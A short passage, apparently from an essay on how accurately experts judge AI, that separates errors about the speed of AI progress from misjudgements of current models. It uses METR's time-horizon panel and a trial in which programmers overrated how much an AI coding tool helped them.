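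Surveys often supply the current score, as the panel did for METR's time horizon. When they do, experts' errors are almost entirely about the speed of progress. These errors are good evidence that experts underestimated progress, but weak evidence that they underrated the models that existed at the time. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. An expert can be wrong about that date, in either direction, and still know exactly how often a current model gets a contract clause or a diagnosis right.

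METR's trial avoids this difficulty. The tools already existed and the programmers gave their last estimate after using them for weeks, so none of that 39-point error can come from misjudging future progress. But the programmers were estimating how much an AI tool helped them, and they could overrate that help without thinking that the model programmed as well as they did, especially since they were rewriting most of its code.
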